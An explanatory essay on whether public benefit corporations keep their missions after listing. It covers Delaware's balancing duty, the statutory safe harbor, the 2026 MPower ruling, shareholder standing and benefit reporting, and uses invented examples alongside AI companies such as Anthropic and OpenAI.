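# Do public benefit corporations keep their missions after going public?

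## What a public benefit corporation is, and what keeping a mission means

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter, the founding document that states its purpose and its shareholders' rights. Its directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. More than forty US states offer some version of this form, but Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found that every PBC listed on the stock market by the end of 2023 had incorporated in Delaware.

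Founders choose the public benefit corporation (PBC) form hoping to raise money from investors without handing over the company's purpose. Some of the best-known recent adopters develop artificial intelligence. According to *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), Anthropic incorporated as a PBC in 2021, OpenAI converted to one in October 2025, and both had reportedly been exploring a stock market listing by June 2026. Whether the form can protect a safety mission from commercial pressure depends on how its parts work, and most of the evidence comes from PBCs that went public earlier.

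### What directors of an ordinary corporation owe

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may be generous to workers, customers or the public, but only within limits, as a dispute over the classified-advertising site craigslist shows. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who together held most of the shares, ran the site largely as a free public service. The auction company eBay owned 28.4 percent and had started to compete with it. In 2008 the two directors adopted a rights plan, which makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to build up a large stake. They told the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, that the plan would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay.

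In 2010 the court rejected the plan. The judge held that because the directors had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

Under the same opinion, a board may still raise wages or give to charity, and judges will not question its rational belief that shareholders will eventually benefit. Miller (2023) describes such spending as part of a multi-step plan, in which a company directs value to employees or customers now because it expects to produce more for shareholders later. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* suggests that the duty may even allow a company to pursue a social objective. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they admitted that they were not trying to maximize the company's value, and because they used their powers as directors against a shareholder who wanted a return. The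 judge remarked that there would have been no one to object if they had been the only shareholders. A founder's legal exposure therefore begins with the first outside investor, and a stock market listing can add thousands more investors.

### How the form arose

Founders worried about this before the craigslist ruling. Maryland had enacted the first benefit corporation law five months earlier, in April 2010. Its sponsor in the lower house, Brian Feldman, said that companies could now serve the community "without fear of being sued by their shareholders", according to Capital News Service's *Maryland Legalizes Socially Conscious Businesses* (2010). In the same article, Jay Coen Gilbert, a co-founder of B Lab, the nonprofit that developed the idea, called Ben & Jerry's the iconic example of why the law was needed. Ben & Jerry's was a listed Vermont ice cream maker with a social mission until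 the multinational Unilever bought it in 2000. RSF Social Finance's *Landmark Legislation Passed in Maryland Creating Benefit Corporations* (2010) described the worry as a fear of losing control among entrepreneurs looking for growth capital.

The new laws dealt mainly with the danger of lawsuits, which is separate from the danger of losing control. If the law requires directors to consider the public, a shareholder can no longer sue them merely for doing so. But whoever buys the shares still gets their votes.

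Vermont passed its own law in May 2010. Delaware, where more than half of US listed companies incorporate, followed in 2013. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force from 1 August 2013, required every PBC to include the label in its name and let an existing corporation convert only with the consent of 90 percent of each class of shares. Amendments in 2015 and 2020 removed most of these restrictions. The label is now optional, and a corporation can become a PBC or stop being one with a simple majority of the shares, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

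The current text of *Public Benefit Corporations*, in the Delaware Code, defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. This definition excludes very little, so a company can choose a purpose that would severely constrain it or one that merely describes the product it already sells.

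### Nonprofits, benefit corporations and Certified B Corps

A PBC is a business, though the word "benefit" leads many people to take it for a charity. It has shareholders, can pay them dividends and can sell itself to the highest bidder. It is also taxed like any other business, as the Maryland General Assembly (2010) noted in its analysis of the original bill. A nonprofit has no shareholders to share its profits. Its principal regulator is the state attorney general, as the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* explains. Being a PBC does not by itself put a company under a regulator of this kind.

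Many states outside Delaware use the name "benefit corporation" for a form based on a model act by William Clark, the lawyer who also wrote Maryland's law. The model act's written requirements are stricter than Delaware's. Maryland's version requires a company to have a material positive impact on society and to report publicly on its performance against a standard set by an outside body, according to CSRwire's *Maryland First State in Union to Pass Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2010). A Delaware PBC picks its own specific benefit and reports to its shareholders at least every two years. It doesn't have to publish the report or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. The law firm Morrison & Foerster judged in 2020 that Delaware's form also gives directors and managers more protection than the model act does.

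Certified B Corp status is separate from PBC status. It is a private certificate that B Lab grants to companies that meet its social and environmental standards, whatever their legal form. More than 10,700 companies in 104 countries hold it, according to B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026), and under new rules independent auditors will check whether they qualify. Many PBCs never apply. The online marketplace Etsy held the certificate as a listed company, but it decided against becoming a PBC and let the certificate lapse. Certification involves an outside check that Delaware law does not require, but it cannot bind a later board and, as Dammann points out, covers only a company's record up to that moment.

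### Two routes to a listed PBC

A company can become a PBC while it is private and then sell its shares to the public. Laureate Education, which operated universities in several countries, was the first to do so. It became a PBC in 2015, after more than twenty years in business, and raised $490 million in its initial public offering in February 2017. The next two, the insurer Lemonade and the egg producer Vital Farms, went public in July 2020. Morrison & Foerster attribute the gap to companies and their bankers avoiding anything unfamiliar that might put investors off when so much money is at stake.

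The other route is to convert after listing. Veeva Systems, a cloud-computing company, was the first to do so, in January 2021, with more than 99 percent support from shareholders, according to the National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public*. The old duty still governs a board that proposes converting. WSGR, the law firm that advised Veeva, tells boards that they must first determine that the change promotes stockholder value, and adds that companies usually see it as matching the legal form to what already makes the business successful. A listed company therefore converts on the argument that purpose and profit agree, so a near-unanimous vote is weak evidence of how the same shareholders would vote if the two conflicted.

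Few companies have taken either route. Dammann counted nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023. Nine held ordinary public offerings, two listed their existing shares directly, and five merged with a SPAC, a listed shell company that exists to take a private business public. The other three became PBCs after listing. For comparison, Ritter, in *The Number of Operating Companies Listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE*, put the number of domestic companies on the main US exchanges at 3,657 at the end of 2025. Private PBCs are far more common. Chen and Mezzanotti found more than 6,000 registrations in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1 percent of the corporations formed there since 2013. With so few listed PBCs, one or two companies can shift an average substantially, so much of the evidence has to come from the histories of single companies.

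### Three tests of a kept mission

People may mean quite different things when they ask whether a PBC has kept its mission, and the answer depends on which they mean.

- **Keeping the status.** The company is still a PBC.
- **Keeping the purpose.** The public benefit in its charter is unchanged. A company can remain a PBC and fail here, for instance by replacing a demanding purpose with a vague one.
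- **Paying for the purpose.** When purpose and profit conflicted, the company gave up profit.

Clearbrook, an invented company, makes household water filters, and its charter purpose is to widen access to safe drinking water. Each year it sells 400,000 basic filters in poor districts at a profit of $2 each, and it sells a premium model at a profit of $12 each. While the factory has spare capacity, the basic filters don't displace premium ones, and they earn a little money and improve the brand's reputation. Then demand for the premium model outgrows the factory, and every basic filter takes the place of a premium one. Keeping the basic line would now mean giving up $10 on each of 400,000 filters, or $4 million a year, so the board closes it.

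Clearbrook is still a PBC with the same charter, and its next report can truthfully describe cleaner water in a great many homes. But it did not follow its stated purpose the one time doing so required a sacrifice.

Closing the line may also have been lawful. The directors' duty to balance does not oblige them to put the purpose first every time, so the third test requires more than the statute does. Still, it is the test that captures the reason for having a PBC. Dammann argues that nobody needs a PBC when shareholders' wealth and the public purpose align, since an ordinary board would make the same choice. Chen and Mezzanotti observe that Delaware law does not specify how managers should strike the balance, and that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from a standard corporation.

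The third test is also by far the hardest to apply. Anyone can look up a company's status and read its charter, but outsiders rarely learn that a board turned down a profitable contract. When they do, the board may well have expected the refusal to help the company's reputation. Whether a refusal is a real sacrifice also depends on the company's earnings. Giving up $4 million is a real sacrifice for a company that earns $10 million a year, but for one that earns $1 billion it is more like a marketing expense.

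### What a listing changes

A private company's shareholders are usually a few founders and funds that have read the charter and negotiated terms. After the company goes public, anyone can buy shares, including funds that have no interest in its purpose and owe a legal duty to their own clients. Some buyers may not notice that the company is a PBC, since its name doesn't have to include the term. These shareholders elect the directors, while the intended beneficiaries, in Clearbrook's case the households without clean water, have no vote.

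Listed companies in the United States have long reported their earnings every quarter, and analysts compare the results with their forecasts. A private board that gives up profit for the company's mission can explain the decision once to a few investors, but at a listed company the same decision becomes a recurring shortfall in the public accounts. Executives and many employees also feel this pressure because they hold stock or options, and once trading begins they can see how a decision affects their own savings. Under Delaware's statute, a director's ownership of shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest when the board balances profit against purpose.

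Activist investors buy stakes in companies they think could earn more, then press for changes. Morrison & Foerster sees the PBC form as a defense for boards whose results disappoint these investors for a quarter or a year. The form probably does protect boards against lawsuits, but an activist who wants to replace the directors can do so without a legal claim by winning enough shareholder votes.

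The greatest threat is a takeover, and Dammann explains why that threat grows as a company gives up more profit for its mission. Suppose Clearbrook had kept its basic line, giving up $4 million a year in profit, and investors value the company at twenty times its annual profit. Its market value would then be $80 million lower. A buyer could offer shareholders $30 million more than the market price, turn Clearbrook into an ordinary corporation, close the line and come out $50 million ahead.

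Morrison & Foerster is more hopeful, arguing that people who buy shares in a PBC are likely to believe in its purpose and less likely to vote it away. Dammann replies that the mission is still at risk even if today's investors are content, because control can change hands. The shareholders in the example could endanger the clean-water mission just by accepting a good price for their shares, without voting against it.

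Such a bid works only if the bidder can buy enough votes. Laureate's earlier owners kept shares with ten times the voting rights of those they sold to the public, so no outsider could remove its PBC status without their consent. This protected the mission from outside investors for as long as those owners wanted to keep it.

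## What directors must do: the duty to balance

Shareholders with enough votes can choose a company's directors, but the board runs the company between elections. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law sets out the duties of a PBC's directors. Subsection (a) imposes the balancing duty, (b) protects directors who carry it out properly, and (c) limits the penalties for those who don't. Courts had rarely addressed these provisions until July 2026, when a Delaware judge ruled on the rescue of a student lender that had run short of cash.

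### Three interests without weights

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the charter. It does not rank these interests or provide a method for comparing them.

Suppose a listed PBC called Halden develops AI software, and its charter purpose is to build AI that benefits the public. Its testers find that criminals could use its new model to break into hospital networks. The board can launch now or delay for six months to fix the weakness. The delay would cost $300 million in profit, after allowing for the lawsuits and bad publicity that attacks might bring. The testers put the chance of serious attacks at 2 percent if Halden launches now and 0.5 percent if it waits, and they estimate that such attacks would do $10 billion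 of harm to patients and hospitals. Waiting would therefore reduce the expected harm by 1.5 percent of $10 billion, or $150 million.

If the directors count a dollar of harm to the public the same as a dollar of profit, they should launch, because waiting would give up $300 million to prevent $150 million of harm. If they count a dollar of harm as more than two dollars of profit, they should wait. Section 365(a) doesn't specify which weight to use. The charter purpose doesn't settle the matter either, because the new model may help a great many people, and waiting would delay it by six months.

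The law professor David Yosifon concludes that the law requires directors to make ethical judgments rather than do this kind of arithmetic. In *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (2025), he takes "balance" in its dictionary sense of pondering how much each thing matters. The three interests will often conflict, and the directors decide which gives way. Boards have revealed little about how they do this. Yosifon cites the legal scholar Michael Dorff, who read the securities filings of several listed PBCs and found no meaningful detail in any of them about how the board intended to weigh purpose against profit.

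A company can require its directors to put its mission ahead of shareholders' interests, which section 365 alone does not do. OpenAI's directors must do this in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

### How the law protects directors

Under the first half of section 365(b), a director owes people no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If Halden launches and criminals attack a hospital, the hospital might have a claim against the company under other laws, but it can't sue the directors for balancing badly. Only shareholders who own enough stock can bring that claim.

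The second half of the subsection is the safe harbor. When a decision involves the balancing duty, the law treats directors as having satisfied their duties to the company and its shareholders if they meet three conditions:

- They informed themselves before deciding.
- They were disinterested, meaning that they had no conflict of interest.
- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

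*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), by two lawyers at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, describes this as a business judgment rule written into statute. Under the business judgment rule, courts ordinarily don't second-guess a board that has no conflict of interest and has informed itself before deciding. None of the three conditions concerns how much weight the directors gave to the public.

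Many Delaware companies have a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness. Such a clause cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty, so shareholders who want damages usually have to prove one of those. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither for this purpose unless a director had a conflict of interest. The same rule applies when the company decides whether it may cover a director's legal costs. Founders who want directors to face damages for ignoring the mission can reverse this protection in the charter.

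Directors of ordinary companies must set up ways to learn about grave problems in the core business and must respond to what they learn. A bad-faith failure to do so breaches their duty of loyalty even if no director gains from it. Yosifon infers that PBC directors are not liable for such failures, at least where the oversight concerns balancing, and he considers this a serious gap. For a company whose stated purpose is safety, the exemption might cover much of the directors' oversight.

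Yosifon may be right about damages, but quotes subsection (c) without the words that confine it to damages clauses and legal costs. The subsection's text does not prevent a court from ordering a board to carry out its duties.

### The rescue of MPower

MPower Financing is an unlisted Delaware PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. It has issued more than $600 million in loans. Its agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. In October 2024 it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed.

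Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. On 20 January the funds offered to lend the company $15 million. On 30 January, one day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million on the condition that they could convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price that later rose to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in MPower's previous funding round, in July 2021. Full conversion would give the two funds nearly 85 percent of the company and cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5 percent to 15 percent.

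The board approved the terms the next day but kept the right to look for a better deal. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board handed the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to find the same amount of money with much less dilution. It opened the company's records to other bidders on 6 March and gave them until 15 March to make offers. A group of existing shareholders offered to raise $20 million, but the adviser turned them away.

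MPower's chief executive and a lawyer at the company's outside law firm recommended a shareholder vote. In mid-March, holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and demand a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without one. The final loan was $28.125 million. A separate agreement let the funds appoint seven directors between them and gave each fund a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, changes to the company's governing documents and the hiring or firing of managers.

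In August 2025, shareholders with nearly 30 percent of the stock sued, accusing the committee of breaching its duties and the two funds of aiding the breach. On 29 July 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed the whole case, and the shareholders cannot bring the same claims again. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) took the facts above from the shareholders' complaint, as judges do when defendants ask them to end a case before trial, and nobody has established what the committee discussed.

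### No duty to get the highest price

The shareholders relied on a rule from *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. When the board of an ordinary company sells control, it must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whose work Cook cites, explained that a board under *Revlon* may compare bidders only on what they would pay, not on how they would treat employees, customers or the environment.

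Cook first distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do under the law, from the standard of review, which is the test a court uses to decide whether they did it. Delaware judges had often conflated the two. As a standard of conduct, *Revlon* requires directors to pursue the best price. Cook held that this cannot apply to a PBC, because section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. Even the shareholders who sued accepted that the court would have to modify the rule.

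The standard of review under *Revlon* is "enhanced scrutiny", in which a court asks whether the directors acted reasonably. It is more demanding than the business judgment rule but less so than the "entire fairness" test, which applies to many conflicted deals. Judges use enhanced scrutiny for sales of control because directors and their advisers may have private reasons to favor a particular deal. Cook observed that the same risk exists at PBCs. A court might therefore apply "PBC enhanced scrutiny" and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

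Cook did not decide whether this test applies. The opinion also cites *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2014) for a narrower possibility. Courts might defer to the board on how to divide a deal's value between shareholders and the public, but still ask whether the board took reasonable steps to maximize the total.

### Why the shareholders lost

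The safe harbor decided the case. Cook put the burden on the shareholders to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed one of the safe harbor's conditions. The shareholders had already conceded that the three committee members had no conflict of interest. They had also conceded that they could not show gross negligence, which the business judgment rule would require for any claim that the committee had not informed itself.

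The shareholders would have lost under enhanced scrutiny too. PBC directors have to inform themselves about three interests, and the complaint concerned only one of them. It alleged that the adviser should have searched harder for a better deal, for instance by approaching large student lenders such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, but did not mention students or the charter purpose. The shareholders argued only in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected the argument because it came too late and lacked specific facts. The shareholders had not used their legal right to request company records before suing.

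The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), reads this part of the reasoning as suggesting that shareholders must allege that directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. On that reading, a board that studied the price closely but never considered the public might still count as informed, which would remove most of what the balancing duty requires. Cook did not have to rule on such a board, and a later judge could well decide that ignoring any one of the three interests is enough to support a claim.

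On the last condition, Cook equated a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve with what Delaware law calls waste. To commit waste, a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", and MPower got money it urgently needed.

The claim that the two funds aided the directors' wrongdoing also failed, because the directors were still protected by the safe harbor in Section 365(b), which treats them as having done no wrong. Most other protections for directors only limit what a court can make them pay, so a court could still find that the directors did wrong and that someone helped them. Section 365(b) therefore also gives some protection to a buyer or lender that deals with a careful PBC board.

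Besides PBC enhanced scrutiny, Cook left open how careful directors must be to count as "informed" when they sell control. Cook also did not decide whether a conflict of interest on the part of any board member removes the protection of subsection (c), or only a conflict on the part of a director who made the decision. Gibson Dunn adds that the opinion did not consider whether the two funds had become controlling shareholders, who can owe duties of their own. The firm warned two days after the ruling that a higher court might review it. The law firm Sidley mentioned no appeal in its September summary, *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026).

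### Launch or delay

Halden's board is not selling control, so a court would probably judge its decision by the more lenient business judgment rule. Suppose the directors read the testers' report, question the people who wrote it, and get an estimate of what the delay would cost. They also hear from a hospital security expert about the likely damage and discuss how each option would serve the charter purpose. They have then informed themselves, whether they vote to launch or to wait.

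They also need to be disinterested. Several directors own Halden stock, but that alone does not disqualify them under section 365(c). A director whose bonus depended on launching this quarter would have a harder time showing they were disinterested, as would one who owned the security firm that Halden would pay to fix the weakness. Such a director would be safer staying out of the vote, as Tilden Park's two directors did at MPower.

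Launching easily passes the waste test because it earns Halden $300 million more in profit than waiting would. Waiting fits the test slightly less easily, since Cook's formula concerns what the company receives, and most of the gain from waiting goes to hospitals and their patients. But Halden would end up with a safer product, and the law requires its directors to consider the public's interests, so it would be strange for a court to find that the company received nothing.

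The safe harbor therefore protects the directors whether they launch or wait. It would also protect them if the delay cost $30 million or the expected harm were $1 billion, as long as they had investigated honestly and some sensible person could agree with them. A judge would examine how they reached the decision but would barely review the decision itself.

Now suppose the directors launch without opening the testers' report. They would probably lose the safe harbor, because they ignored important information available to them. A shareholder with a large enough stake could ask a court to make them reconsider, but the model might have been on sale for months by the time a judge ruled. If Halden's charter has the usual clause on damages and no director had a conflict of interest, subsection (c) would probably spare the directors from paying anything.

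Law firms advise boards to document their balancing. Greco and Guarnera suggest recording in the minutes that directors considered each of the three interests. Gibson Dunn also recommends making a record, though it notes that the court did not require one. Such minutes would help Halden's directors defend a launch just as well as a delay, so they are poor evidence that a company has given anything up for its purpose.

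### Freedom to refuse, and freedom from challenge

Strine made the best-known case for the form in *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"* (2014), when he was chief justice. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of the paper, he complained that scholars who urge managers to act responsibly forget who has power over those managers. In an ordinary company, only shareholders have enforceable rights. Strine argued that the PBC statute makes managers more able to do the right thing and gives them an "enforceable duty" to do it.

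This added ability is limited, because an ordinary board may already help the public if it expects shareholders to gain in the long run. Chang (2024), a critic of the form, argues that conventional companies already have wide latitude, partly because many states have laws that let directors consider employees, customers and communities. Delaware has no such general law, and Halden's board believes the delay will cost shareholders money even in the long run. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who admitted this would face the same legal trouble as craigslist's directors. As directors of a PBC, they can record their actual reason and still have the law's protection.

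Yosifon argues that the same freedom can make a company more dangerous. Corporate law already gives boards great power over how to pursue profit. The PBC statute also lets them choose among purposes and makes them harder to sue. Yosifon imagines an AI company with an environmental purpose. Its board decides that faster AI will eventually help the planet, and that this justifies calamitous local damage from generating the power to train its models. The board could sincerely believe it was balancing the company's purposes. Yosifon therefore sees no reason to expect PBCs to be gentler than other companies and suspects that some may be more extreme. The protection from lawsuits may also explain why investors who care only about profit put money into PBCs.

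Chang criticizes the statutes for having "toothless accountability mechanisms" while also increasing directors' risk of liability. *Drakes Landing* supports the first criticism far more than the second. Holders of more than half of MPower's stock objected to the deal, and holders of nearly a third went to court, but the directors did not have to go to trial. They won without showing that they had considered the students at all. This was partly because the shareholders' complaint was weak, and a better-prepared one might get further.

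The case also supports Strine's point that a PBC board selling the company no longer has to take the highest bid. It could choose a buyer who offers less but would look after the mission. But nobody at MPower did that. The shareholders wanted more money, and no rival bidder had promised to do more for students. The court has yet to hear a case about a board that gave up a large sum for its purpose, or one accused of sacrificing its purpose for profit. The decision also concerned a private company in an emergency, not a listed one under steady pressure to earn more. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on AI companies, writes that the corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise", and the ruling does not contradict that.

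PBC directors have little to fear from judges, but shareholders can replace them. Strine recognized that the model depends on shareholders and that socially responsible funds would have to vote with their "long-term consciences" and resist quick gains. At MPower, the agreement the committee approved lets the two funds appoint seven directors. Those directors, who will owe their seats to the investors, will have the same wide discretion to balance students' interests against investors' returns.

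## Who can enforce the duty, and what the public can see

Only shareholders with enough stock can enforce the balancing duty. The students who borrow from MPower could not have sued its directors over the rescue, even if the company had then stopped lending to them. Customers, workers and intended beneficiaries have to rely on what a PBC discloses and on laws that apply to every business.

### Who can bring a balancing suit

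Section 367 of the Delaware Code covers any suit to enforce the balancing duty, including a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. At an unlisted PBC, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares on the day they file. At a PBC listed on a national exchange, they must own either 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two percent of a $100 million company is $2 million, so the $2 million threshold applies at any larger listed company.

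In November 2026, Anthropic completed an initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, 24,097 shares, or about one in every 47,000 offered, are worth just over $2 million, which is enough for standing, the legal right to bring a case. Shareholders can pool their stock, so 241 people with 100 shares each would also qualify. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), two percent of the company would cost about $30 billion.

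Most of the difference came from the listing. Before it, only the 2 percent test applied, so shareholders would have needed about $19 billion of stock to bring the same suit, based on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in a May 2026 funding round.

Even $2 million in stock is more than shareholders need to bring a derivative suit at an ordinary corporation. Section 327, Delaware's general rule on these suits, sets no minimum holding, as Open Casebook points out. It does require shareholders to have owned stock when the board made the decision they are challenging, and section 367 keeps that condition. A campaign group that wants to sue a PBC's directors this way must therefore buy shares before the decision is made.

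Only shareholders with enough stock can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Anthropic's charter purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but a person harmed by its models cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Employees and customers can't either, unless they own enough stock. No public official enforces the duty, although two state attorneys general negotiated terms with OpenAI.

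Even Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would probably not qualify to enforce the duty on its own. The trust holds a single share, which it cannot sell and which earns it nothing (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Its power is to choose and remove directors, and its trustees can elect most of the company's board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls organizing as a PBC the company's "first step".

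The model act behind many other states' benefit corporation laws lets somewhat more people sue. Its "benefit enforcement proceeding" is the only way to take a company or its directors to court for neglecting the public benefit. The company, a director or a large enough shareholder can start one, and the charter or bylaws can extend the right to others, such as a charity or a group of customers. But the act, as published by B Lab, also frees the company from paying damages for any failure to create a public benefit.

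### Why so few shareholders sue

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or plan to be soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Yet Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes the MPower ruling as the first on PBC directors' duties. Shareholders would have little reason to sue even if boards balanced competing interests badly, so the lack of earlier rulings is weak evidence that boards have balanced them well.

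Suppose Halden, the invented AI company whose new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, is worth $60 billion. Its directors launch the model without opening the testers' report, so they probably lose the safe harbor. A shareholder with $2 million of stock owns one thirty-thousandth of Halden, so their share of the extra $300 million in profit is $10,000. If the shareholder sues and the court orders a delay, they lose that $10,000 and will probably have spent far more on lawyers.

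Damages would not help much. In a derivative suit, any money goes to the company, so the shareholder gains only if the stock becomes more valuable. Halden's charter probably spares the directors from paying anyway. The larger problem is that Halden has no obvious loss for its directors to repay, because the launch made money for the company and harmed the hospitals and their patients. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have little reason to take such a case.

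A campaign group might sue on principle. It could buy $2 million of Halden stock in advance and sell it later, so its main costs would be legal fees and the risk that the share price falls. But the safe harbor would probably defeat the suit if the directors had read the report and discussed it before launching.

Shareholders have a much stronger financial reason to sue when they think a board has given up too much profit than when they think it has neglected the mission. The balancing duty also protects their returns, so they can use the same kind of suit to claim that the board favored the public. MPower's shareholders went to court over their own money. If balancing suits become more common, they may well push boards toward profit more often than toward the mission.

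### What a PBC must report

Shareholders who do care about the purpose need to know how the company is pursuing it. Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to identify itself as one in every notice of a shareholder meeting. At least once every two years it must also send shareholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The statement has four parts:

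- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has done;
- an assessment of its success.

The board chooses the goal and the measure, and the company then assesses its own performance. The law does not require it to publish the statement, use an outside standard or get an outside audit. Section 366 sets no penalty for a late or empty statement. The $2 million threshold covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty, so a shareholder with far less stock could perhaps ask a court to order a missing statement, though winning would not change any of the company's decisions.

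Clearbrook, the hypothetical water filter maker, closed the basic line it sold in poor districts to make room for premium filters. Suppose its board had made supplying clean water its objective and measured progress by the liters its filters clean. Each premium filter replaces a basic one, so if both clean the same amount of water, the total does not fall. The board can accurately report that it met its objective, even though the poor districts no longer get any filters.

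States that follow the model act make this harder by generally requiring a yearly report that the public can read. In California, a benefit corporation must send the report to shareholders within 120 days of the end of its financial year and post it on its website, according to SPZ Legal's *Benefit Corporation Reporting Requirements*. The New Hampshire General Court's *Preparation of Annual Benefit Report* requires a company to describe how it pursued its public benefit, how far it succeeded and what got in the way. Clearbrook would have trouble writing such a report honestly without mentioning the closed line.

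The model act's outside standard also stops a company from reporting only on its chosen cause. The Illinois General Assembly's statute, for example, applies the standard to a company's overall impact on society and the environment. Reiser (2011) identified the use of outside standard setters as one of the main differences between benefit corporations and other hybrids of business and charity.

But a company that must use an outside standard can still do the assessment itself. Colorado General Assembly's *SB182* (2012), a similar bill, stated that no third party needed to perform or audit the assessment. These stricter rules also did not apply to the listed PBCs that Dammann counted, which were all Delaware companies.

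### How many companies comply

The stricter rules have not produced many reports either. *An Early Report on Benefits Reports* (Murray, 2015) used hand-collected data on early benefit corporations and found that fewer than 10 percent had complied with the reporting requirement. *Understanding and Improving Benefit Corporation Reporting* (Murray, 2016) attributed the low compliance to the lack of a proper way to enforce the requirement, and argued that the laws were also too vague about what a report should contain.

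Those companies had adopted the form when it was a few years old, and some of their owners may not have known that they had to produce a report. The rate could be higher now. Researchers later searched the websites of 1,530 benefit corporations for reports and found some excellent ones. But the companies that produced them had either focused on social responsibility before adopting the form or held B Lab's certificate, so the legal requirement may have had little to do with the quality of their reports.

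Nobody can do the same count for Delaware, because PBCs there don't have to make their statements public. Data on the whole field is thin, which the Grunin Center attributes to most social enterprises being private companies. Some listed PBCs publish voluntarily, such as the egg producer Vital Farms, which puts out an annual impact report. But these companies can also stop publishing or leave out whatever went badly.

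Lawyers' advice gives some idea of how companies approach public benefit reporting. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide for startups, tells boards to review public benefit measures regularly, but tells early-stage companies to keep their first reports simple and "minimally scoped for compliance". This is sensible for a small startup, though it means a company can go public without ever having produced a detailed account of its mission.

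### Suits by customers and investors

People who cannot bring a balancing suit may still sue over what a company told them. Customers can sue under consumer-protection and warranty law, and investors under securities law. Vital Farms has faced both kinds of suit.

In 2021, a group of egg buyers sued Vital Farms in a federal court in Texas with help from the PETA Foundation, part of an animal rights organization. They alleged that the company had misled them into paying a premium by falsely claiming that its hens were treated ethically and humanely. One buyer, Nicholas Usler, had believed that the hens enjoyed "freedom from undue pain and distress", according to PETA's *Warren Resident Sues Major Egg Seller*. It also says Vital Farms' eggs cost up to seven times as much as ordinary eggs. The judge refused to dismiss the case, according to PETA's *Victory* (2022).

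The PETA Foundation left the case in May 2023. In September 2024, Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all buyers as a class (*Usler et al v. Vital Farms, Inc. et al*). He also upheld an order excluding their expert's report and dismissed two plaintiffs' claims, along with the express warranty claims under New York, Florida and Michigan law, but let the other claims continue. According to Vital Farms (2025), the remaining plaintiffs had agreed to drop the case by January 2025, and the company paid them nothing.

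Losing the class probably mattered most. Someone who overpaid by a few dollars a carton cannot afford years of litigation alone, and lawyers take such cases because thousands of small claims add up to a large sum. The court never decided whether Vital Farms had treated its hens as advertised, though the company took the outcome as validation of its farming standards.

Even so, shoppers with no stake in Vital Farms got further than holders of nearly 30 percent of MPower's stock, whose case ended before they could obtain evidence from the directors. The shoppers could argue that particular claims on the company's products were false, without having to persuade a judge that the board had weighed competing interests badly. But consumer law mainly protects people who bought something, so it would do little for a patient in a hospital that criminals attacked with Halden's model.

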